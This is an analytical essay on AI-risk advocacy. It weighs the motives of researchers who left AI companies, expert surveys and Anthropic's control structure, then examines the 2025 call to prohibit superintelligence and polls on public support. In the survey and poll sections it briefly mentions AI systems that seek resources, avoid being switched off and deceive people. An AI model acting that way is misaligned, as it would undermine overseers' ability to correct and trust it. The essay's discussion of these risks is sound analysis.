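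The transcript also partly supports Karpf's view. When MIRI published it, it described its guests as members of the effective altruism community. One of them, Holden Karnofsky, went on to lead Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, and joined Anthropic in 2025. So the transcript shows that Amodei didn't invent his fear for profit, but also that thirteen years ago he was in the small circle that Karpf suspects of talking itself into that fear.

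### What the resigners gave up

Alexander writes that Coxon "likely" gave up millions of dollars in shares. Mills interviewed Coxon for Axios the day after he resigned and reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months. Employees have to stay for six before they own any of the shares they have been promised, so he left with none. (Stauffer gives his time there as six weeks, which would put him even further from owning any.) Coxon has not said publicly how large his grant was. Suppose that it was worth $4 million over four years. If he had waited two more months, he would have owned

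$4 million × (6 ÷ 48) = $0.5 million

To get the other $3.5 million, he would have had to stay in a job that he thought might help kill everyone. On these invented figures, he gave up half a million dollars by refusing to wait eight weeks, and "millions" only if future pay counts as a loss. Half a million is still a lot to give up for a stunt, especially with a share sale on the way.

Coxon said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but he still owns shares in OpenAI. Those shares could rise in value if his warnings of doom work as advertising, or fall if the warnings lead to strict limits on training.

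Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although Alexander says this could have cost him $2 million. OpenAI withdrew its threat to his shares after the threat became public, so he seems not to have lost the money. His willingness to lose it is still good evidence that he was sincere.

Karpf predicted on September 10 that Coxon would "most likely" have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. Two months later, a student newspaper still introduced him only as a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. But Karpf's general point is fair, because people who leave often do well. Kokotajlo now runs a non-profit and appeared on TIME's list of the most influential people in AI. Paul Christiano, another of Alexander's examples, left OpenAI in 2021 and later got a senior post at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic's founders gained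 the most from resigning. They quit OpenAI and started a company that made them billionaires, though they made their money by building AI, not by warning about it.

### Researchers outside the companies

Alexander's examples of worried outsiders include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize with Yann LeCun in 2018. "Neither was affiliated with a major AI company," he writes. This is wrong about Hinton, who, as Alexander himself notes in the same paragraph, quit Google in 2023. He had worked there for ten years. Hinton is therefore a former insider, though still a useful witness because he gave up the job to speak freely. Bengio is a better example of an outsider, as he has spent his career at a university, though he co-founded a start-up and once advised Microsoft. Alexander also writes that Bengio said he "regretted his life's work". The New York Times reported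 almost those words from Hinton in 2023, while Bengio told the BBC that he felt "lost".

LeCun isn't worried, and Alexander points out that LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion. That is a fair use of the symmetry test, but LeCun's doubts are years older than his company, so by the timing test he deserves the same credit as Amodei. Christiano is not much of an outsider, because he was one of the first trustees of the body that now elects most of Anthropic's board. Alexander is also defending his friends, since he helped write *AI 2027*, a forecast published by Kokotajlo's organisation.

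His case depends much more on the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues. Besides the majority who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a comparable disaster, 72 per cent of its 1,580 respondents wanted AI safety research to get more priority. Alexander says that researchers outside the companies are "just as concerned" as those inside, but he gives no separate figures for the two groups. Suppose that a quarter of the respondents worked for companies and that 90 per cent of them gave the danger at least a 10 per cent chance, compared with 40 per cent of the academics. The overall figure would be

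0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 40 = 52.5 per cent

More than half of all respondents would then be worried, even though most academics were not. The real gap between academics and other respondents may be small or reversed, but the combined figure can't show this. It does show that worry about AI extends well beyond the companies and the rationalists, because the survey covered people who present papers at the main conferences, and they come from far more than one community.

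Researchers had criticised the previous round of the survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, had received money from Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist funders. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to answer them. Some questions required respondents to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine better than people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that the survey had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace replied that it was worth having at least one survey on whether researchers feared extinction,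 and that she had written one of the best articles on the arguments against that fear.

The low response is a bigger problem than the funding. About 20,000 researchers were invited and about 14 per cent answered. Half of those who answered put the chance of the very bad outcome at 5 per cent or more. Among everyone invited, the share who held that view could be anywhere from 7 per cent, if none of the people who ignored the invitation agreed, to 93 per cent, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but we can't tell from the survey where between them the true share lies. Mitchell suspected that it attracted junior people and people keen to be heard. The later survey had fewer respondents and a higher figure, perhaps because people had grown more worried, or because the worried were more willing to reply.

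Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts helps explain why they disagree. While 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. The sample is small, but if it is typical, most AI experts have not heard of one of the main arguments for the danger, and their worry or lack of it is weak evidence about whether that argument is sound.

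The best comparison may be with people who have no career in AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts argue for months with "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. The discussion barely narrowed the gap. This supports Karpf, because skilled outsiders heard the arguments and weren't persuaded. But people outside a closed community can also be wrong together. The superforecasters gave AI only about a 2 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts about 9 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

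Money makes some outside opinions less independent than they look. Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, depends on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of such funding, which could reach $40 billion a year, depends on two AI companies going public. Investigators whose future grants will come from AI fortunes have a reason to be gentle with the companies. *What just happened?*, an essay from inside the movement, complains that the movement hardly criticised the companies until recently. This financial interest would lead researchers to play down the danger, so it can't easily explain why so many of them are alarmed.

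### Building what they fear

One might ask why Amodei builds AI if he believes his warnings. He answers that refusing to build it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that its competitors will copy it.

Suppose that the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent if a careful company stays in the race and 12 per cent if it leaves the lead to more careless rivals. The company should stay. But if its presence also makes its rivals hurry, and this adds three points, the risk if it stays is 13 per cent, and it should leave. Nobody can measure the real figures to within a few points, and the company has billions of dollars at stake in staying.

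So critics who suspect motivated reasoning have mostly been wrong to focus on the belief that AI might kill everyone, which is awkward for an AI company. They have more reason to suspect the company's belief that everyone will be safer if it stays in front, because that belief suits its interests. Coxon told Axios that fear of OpenAI and China, which sometimes struck him as excessive, can help justify pushing ahead. Every company in the race can sincerely reason the same way.

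By November Coxon had become openly suspicious of his former employers. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) quotes him telling a Stanford audience that the companies "only give lip service to slowing down" so that their staff won't leave in large numbers. Hubinger thinks Anthropic is doing its best. Both men believe in the danger and have worked inside the company, but they disagree about whether its leaders mean what they say.

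Amodei's essay doesn't settle the question of his motives, because he promised little that would hurt Anthropic. Letting in evaluators means spending some money and giving up some secrecy, but the steps that would really slow the company depend on its competitors or on governments. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "commercial advantage". Anthropic says it delayed training a recent model to improve security, which is a real sacrifice if the delay was long. Amodei seems to have doubts about motives within his own company. Axios reported in August that he worried people were joining for the wrong reasons, and Mills describes a blunt question about money that interviewers now ask candidates.

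Karpf claimed that rationalists think they are cleverer than everyone else and don't want governments to interfere. Coxon doesn't fit this description well. He wants an international agency to monitor AI chips and limit companies to using 5 per cent of their computing power for training, and he told his audience that public pressure was the way to get it. But he also said that most of the public opposes AI for the wrong reasons, and called political activism "kind of cringe". When the political scientist Rob Reich asked Coxon whether he would prefer a benevolent technocrat to solve all the problems, he said, "Yeah, ideally." Coxon has a good case that private companies shouldn't decide for humanity, but he seems less sure that humanity should decide for itself.

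### Who controls Anthropic

The October 26 filing is better evidence of who holds power than anyone's declared intentions. Fortune reported at the time that public shareholders get almost no control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own shares, elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, a holding company of the seven co-founders owns a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined.

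In 2023, Anthropic justified the trust by arguing that ordinary directors answer to shareholders, while AI could greatly harm or benefit people who own no shares. A board chosen by people with no money at stake should be freer to put safety before profit. This is a reasonable argument for taking power away from investors, but it doesn't explain why so much of that power should go to seven founders. People who own no shares don't get a vote either, since Anthropic picked the first trustees and the trustees choose their successors.

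The founders have also each promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which they can do without losing any votes. If they keep the promise, it will be strong evidence against greed, because few people give away that much of their fortune for the sake of appearances. It will not be evidence against a wish for control, because they will still have their votes. A founder who sincerely feared a reckless owner would want this arrangement, but so would one who liked being in charge. Richard Ngo described this difficulty when he called the AI safety community structurally power-seeking.

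Coxon also claimed at Stanford that people in AI safety circles had privately discussed whether a coup led by Anthropic against the US government would benefit the world. The claim is second-hand and uncorroborated. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show that anyone wanted a coup, because researchers also discuss coups carried out with AI to prevent them.

The trust is a check on the founders because they can't choose most of the directors. Its power has no end date, but the company's rules allow for amendments, so the trust's strength depends on how hard those rules are to change. The founders' control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the holding company. Until then, an outsider who lost confidence in them would have to persuade the trustees, a court or a government, because buying shares wouldn't help.

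## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and its claim to public support

A year before Coxon resigned, another campaign proposed giving the public a veto over the most powerful AI. On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and the result controllable, and until the ban's end had "strong public buy-in".

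### What counts as buy-in

The statement doesn't define "strong public buy-in". It could mean 55 per cent support or 80 per cent, in one country or in all of them, and nobody is responsible for measuring it. A government that wanted to lift the ban could commission a poll designed to show support and cite the result as evidence of buy-in.

The condition also requires the public to agree before the ban ends, but not before it begins. A reasonable defence is that a company needs permission to build a chemical plant beside a village, while the villagers don't need permission to go on living without one. But a ban can hurt people too, such as a patient whose disease a superintelligence might have cured.

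Even the signatories read the sentence differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, though the sentence calls for a prohibition.

### From Steve Bannon to Susan Rice

Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories on the first day. A later count on the statement's page was 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō, and the Future of Life Institute's 2026 list of open letters appears to give 134,015. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, emphasises how little the signatories have in common. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, both signed. Other signatories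 include a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, Prince Harry, the actor Stephen Fry and Paolo Benanti, the Franciscan who had criticised Peter Thiel. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed again, but the heads of the leading AI companies, who had signed the 2023 sentence on extinction, did not.

This list does better on the comparison test than the one from 2023. Bannon and Rice agree about very little, and neither would obviously profit from a ban. The statement is therefore hard to dismiss as the project of one party, one industry or one group of friends in California. But people sign a petition only if they already agree with it. Even on the highest count, the signatories are only about one in 60,000 people worldwide, and their number would be the same whether everyone else was indifferent or strongly opposed.

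### The institute's poll

To show that the public agreed, the Future of Life Institute released a poll alongside the statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the report on the poll, describes a survey of 2,000 American adults that the firm Bryson Gillette conducted between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Participants read a short text that described "superhuman AI" as able to make discoveries far beyond human researchers, outmanoeuvre human organisations and design better versions of itself. The text also mentioned that supporters expected "enormous benefits" and that critics warned of "extreme risks".

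According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34 per cent thought it should be developed only once it was confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. Transformer disclosed that the institute funds its publisher. The institute added the two groups for its headline figure of 64 per cent. The sum is fair, since both groups oppose building it now, but just over half of them would accept it under those conditions.

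The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". In the poll, 5 per cent wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and Tegmark apparently counted everyone else as opposed to a race. But the other 95 per cent include people who have no opinion or are content to let companies proceed, and they haven't rejected a race. The pollster classed 16 per cent as "bought in", a group that combines the 5 per cent with people who would leave development to normal business processes. Another 16 per cent were ambiguous, and about 4 per cent fitted none of the groups.

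The institute also asked whether various benefits were good reasons to develop superhuman AI, and whether various risks were good reasons not to. The table shows the percentage of respondents who thought each was a good reason.

| Reasons to develop it | % | Reasons not to develop it | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving all major scientific challenges | 67 | Possible extinction of humanity | 66 |
| Creating abundance | 66 | AI becoming impossible to control | 66 |
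| Competing with other countries | 59 | Power concentrated in whoever creates it | 65 |
| Ending disease, ageing and death | 58 | AI replacing human decision-making | 65 |
| Exploring and settling space | 56 | AI improving beyond human intervention | 64 |
| Expanding human abilities and consciousness | 53 | Transformation of human society and values | 61 |

Extinction ranked first among the risks by less than the margin of error, so the poll doesn't show that people oppose superintelligence mainly because it might kill them. Oddly, a third of participants didn't consider possible human extinction a good reason to hold back. Some presumably didn't believe in the risk, and others may have been confused at being asked to call a terrible outcome "good".

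Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the opposition. Among participants who scored high on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72 per cent were against building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 per cent of those who scored low. But participants earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down. People who already found AI alarming were more likely to get those questions right, so the quiz measured worry as well as knowledge. Participants who called themselves experts were more in favour of building it.

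The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) calls its survey results a "clear mandate" for caution and strong oversight. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's director, said that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether it was acceptable: "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." The institute had surveyed 2,000 people, all in the United States, which has about 4 per cent of the world's population.

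### Pollsters with nothing to sell

A campaign group that pays for a poll can choose the questions, so independent surveys are more useful. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in the same month and reported that people saw both risks and benefits. In December, eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development of AI to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China, but they agreed much less about who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Fox News Poll*).

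The most reliable sample comes from a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which recruits its panel by random selection. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent held that view, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, while 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. Bryson Gillette, the firm the institute had used, asked 1,000 registered voters that month specifically about superintelligence. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed letting companies build it.

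Opinion varies much more in other countries. YouGov found in January 2025 that 60 per cent of Britons would outlaw AI smarter than humans, though the campaign group ControlAI had paid for the poll. That spring Pew, an American research centre, asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. About half of Americans, Italians, Australians, Brazilians and Greeks were more concerned, but only 16 per cent of South Koreans were. Pew also found that 89 per cent of Indians trusted their own government to regulate AI, compared with 44 per cent of Americans.

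Pew's question about daily life covers chatbots and job applications as well as superintelligence, so South Koreans might still want superintelligence banned, but American support for a ban doesn't show that they do. If "public buy-in" means worldwide buy-in, people in the more optimistic countries might want to lift a ban that Americans and Britons wanted to keep.

### Stopping and slowing down

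In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill announced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new regulator set rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. The firm released the figures the day after Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have influenced them much.

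Three weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered American adults four options for the pace of development instead of a yes or no. 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until somebody could evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. A sponsor of the bill could cite the earlier poll to say that two-thirds of voters want a pause, while an opponent could use this one to say that seven in ten adults don't. The samples and proposals differed, but the option to slow down probably accounts for most of the gap. Many people who want slower AI development will say yes to a pause if that is the only restriction offered. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

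The institute's poll has the same problem. Asked about several policies one at a time, 73 per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. The proportion who supported both must be at least

73 + 64 − 100 = 37 per cent

Many participants probably just approved of anything that sounded careful, though someone could want a pause first and slow development afterwards. Such a poll can't measure which policy participants would choose if they could have only one.

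Sponsors get different results largely because they ask about different things. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from a group that favours regulation, reports that 86 per cent of likely voters want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), from an industry association, reports that 75 per cent of voters want a single national AI policy and that 69 per cent worry about other countries moving faster. The same voter could easily agree with all of this, so the useful test is to make voters choose. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* did so in April 2026 and found that most preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

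### Extinction and more familiar fears

Americans are worried about extinction, but they usually worry more about what other people will do with AI. In a March 2025 YouGov poll that the institute cites, 37 per cent were concerned that AI could end the human race, while 74 per cent were concerned that it would concentrate power in technology companies. By September 2026, Quinnipiac found 73 per cent at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Fear has probably grown, but the polls can't show by how much, because Quinnipiac's "could potentially threaten" is easier to agree with than YouGov's "could cause the end of".

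When Quinnipiac made people choose, 52 per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent about AI agents doing it on their own. The first category could include fraud, spying and weapons. Job losses are also a strong rival concern. An earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 per cent a year before. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, the Associated Press story on the September poll, that about eight in ten adults gave high priority to keeping AI under human control and about as many to protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told them his main worry was a stream of self-driving lorries on the motorway.

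### What a majority can give an advocate

Pollsters with different sponsors and politics keep finding that most Americans want AI to slow down and want companies to meet safety standards. Advocates who ask for this aren't imposing the fears of a tiny minority. The polls therefore weaken the accusation of Cremer and Kemp, who suspected that a small group was treating its own values as humanity's, though some of the advocates' values are unusual. Fewer Americans want development to stop, and fewer still want it never to resume.

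Advocates may have partly created the majority by frightening people, especially after the warnings of September 2026. But people persuaded by a campaign are still entitled to their opinion, and a critic who says they were misinformed needs to show where the campaign was wrong.

Public support for a policy still doesn't authorise its advocates to speak for the public. Suppose a poll finds that 64 per cent of a street want a lower speed limit, which one resident has been demanding. She can tell the council that most of her neighbours agree with her, but she can't accept a compromise for them, because they never appointed her to negotiate. An advocate who helps to write an AI treaty is in the same position. In the institute's own poll, participants' first choices to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI were international scientific organisations and national regulators, which suggests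 whom people would appoint.

People may also hold an opinion without caring much about it. Take the 68 per cent who supported the pause and the 25 per cent who opposed it, and suppose that 2 per cent of the supporters would change their vote over the issue, but 8 per cent of the opponents would. Those last two figures are invented. A politician who backed the pause would gain

0.68 × 2 = 1.36 per cent

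of the electorate and lose

0.25 × 8 = 2 per cent

She would lose votes by doing what most voters wanted. A group that spoke for the 68 per cent would report their opinion correctly but exaggerate what those people were prepared to do about it.

People also disagree about who should act for them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither American party to handle AI well. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43 per cent thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, while 22 per cent thought it hardly mattered. Many others were somewhere in between and might change their minds if they learned more about the subject.

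### Asking people who have had time to think

Citizens' assemblies and juries give people an afternoon, or several days, to consider a question. The organisers choose a group of ordinary people that resembles the population, pay them to attend, let them question experts, and ask for a decision at the end.

Two juries in Manchester and Coventry did this for AI in 2019, on behalf of health researchers and Britain's data protection regulator. Each had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors decided how much accuracy they would give up for a system that could explain its decisions. They compared three systems, ranging from an accurate one that gave no explanations to a less accurate one that gave full explanations, for each of four uses, which were diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation scheme. Expert witnesses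 described how such systems work and argued for each side, and the jurors discussed the question in small groups before voting.

Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported the results in 2021. In the two medical cases the jurors preferred accuracy, because a wrong diagnosis can kill someone. For job applicants and offenders they valued explanations at least as much, because people who know the reason for a decision can challenge it or do better next time. A poll on whether AI decisions should be explained would probably have found a large majority in favour and missed this distinction. The regulator used the findings in its 2020 guidance, where it advised organisations to fit the explanation to the setting. The jurors had a modest effect on policy, but 36 people in two English cities can't speak for Britain or for humanity.

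Opinions can change a lot in these meetings. In September 2019, researchers from Stanford brought more than 500 American voters to Texas for a weekend and asked them the same questions before and after. The share of Republicans who wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave the country before applying to return legally fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Opinions about superintelligence are newer and probably less firm, so discussion might change them even more, in either direction.

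The organisers can still decide the outcome by choosing the question. In 2023 Meta commissioned a similar exercise with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Most participants thought it was acceptable for chatbots to behave like humans, as long as users were told. The agenda did not include whether Meta should build superintelligence, though participants might have had views on that too.

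Ireland offers a better model for measuring buy-in because it gave a group of citizens time to deliberate before the whole electorate voted. An assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on the country's abortion ban, and 64 per cent of those voting recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. Parliament then put the constitutional ban to a referendum in May 2018, and 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal it.

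Nobody can hold a worldwide referendum, but in 2021 organisers held a Global Assembly on the climate, with 100 members chosen by a lottery weighted by population. It had little visible influence on governments. But an assembly on superintelligence chosen the same way would include about four Americans and would give Aguirre a better claim to have asked humanity.

### A prime minister, a pope and several companies

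On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". He called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree during Britain's 2027 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check their work. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

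Burnham has a mandate that the Future of Life Institute lacks, because British voters can remove his government. But British voters are less than 1 per cent of humanity, and the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose governments don't face competitive national elections. Elected leaders also disagree with each other. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that Trump told a United Nations meeting in September that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham proposed global principles there. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI. He still has the authority to decide American policy, but his election is poor evidence of what Americans want done about AI, because people vote for a president on many issues at once.

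The compact is also weaker than the Statement on Superintelligence, because Burnham wants humans to keep control of AI but doesn't ask anyone to stop building it. Someone has to decide what "we want", and the fourth guardrail requires the public to be confident but doesn't give the public a vote.

Pope Leo XIV claims a different kind of authority. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution and AI was bringing another one. He devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. Catholic World News reported that on October 30, 2026, he told AI scientists that humans must oversee decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. He thought many of the right ethical principles were already known, but the world lacked institutions,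 especially international ones, to apply them.

The Pope leads about 1.4 billion Catholics, far more people than have signed any petition, but they didn't elect him and many disagree with him about other things. He doesn't need their agreement to say what he thinks is right, because he isn't claiming to report what people want. Non-Catholics can judge his reasons as they would anyone else's. A government that cited him as proof that humanity wanted an international regulator would be making a claim he hadn't made.

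AI companies claim in their founding documents to work for humanity. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and its 2018 charter says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must manage another person's affairs in that person's interest, as a trustee does with a child's inheritance, and can be sued for failing to do so. Humanity can't sue OpenAI for breaking its charter, and OpenAI decides for itself what would benefit everyone. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which leaves the same judgement to Anthropic.

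In 2023, Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half, and the company trained an experimental model on the public's version. Anthropic did not ask the participants whether it should keep building more powerful AI.
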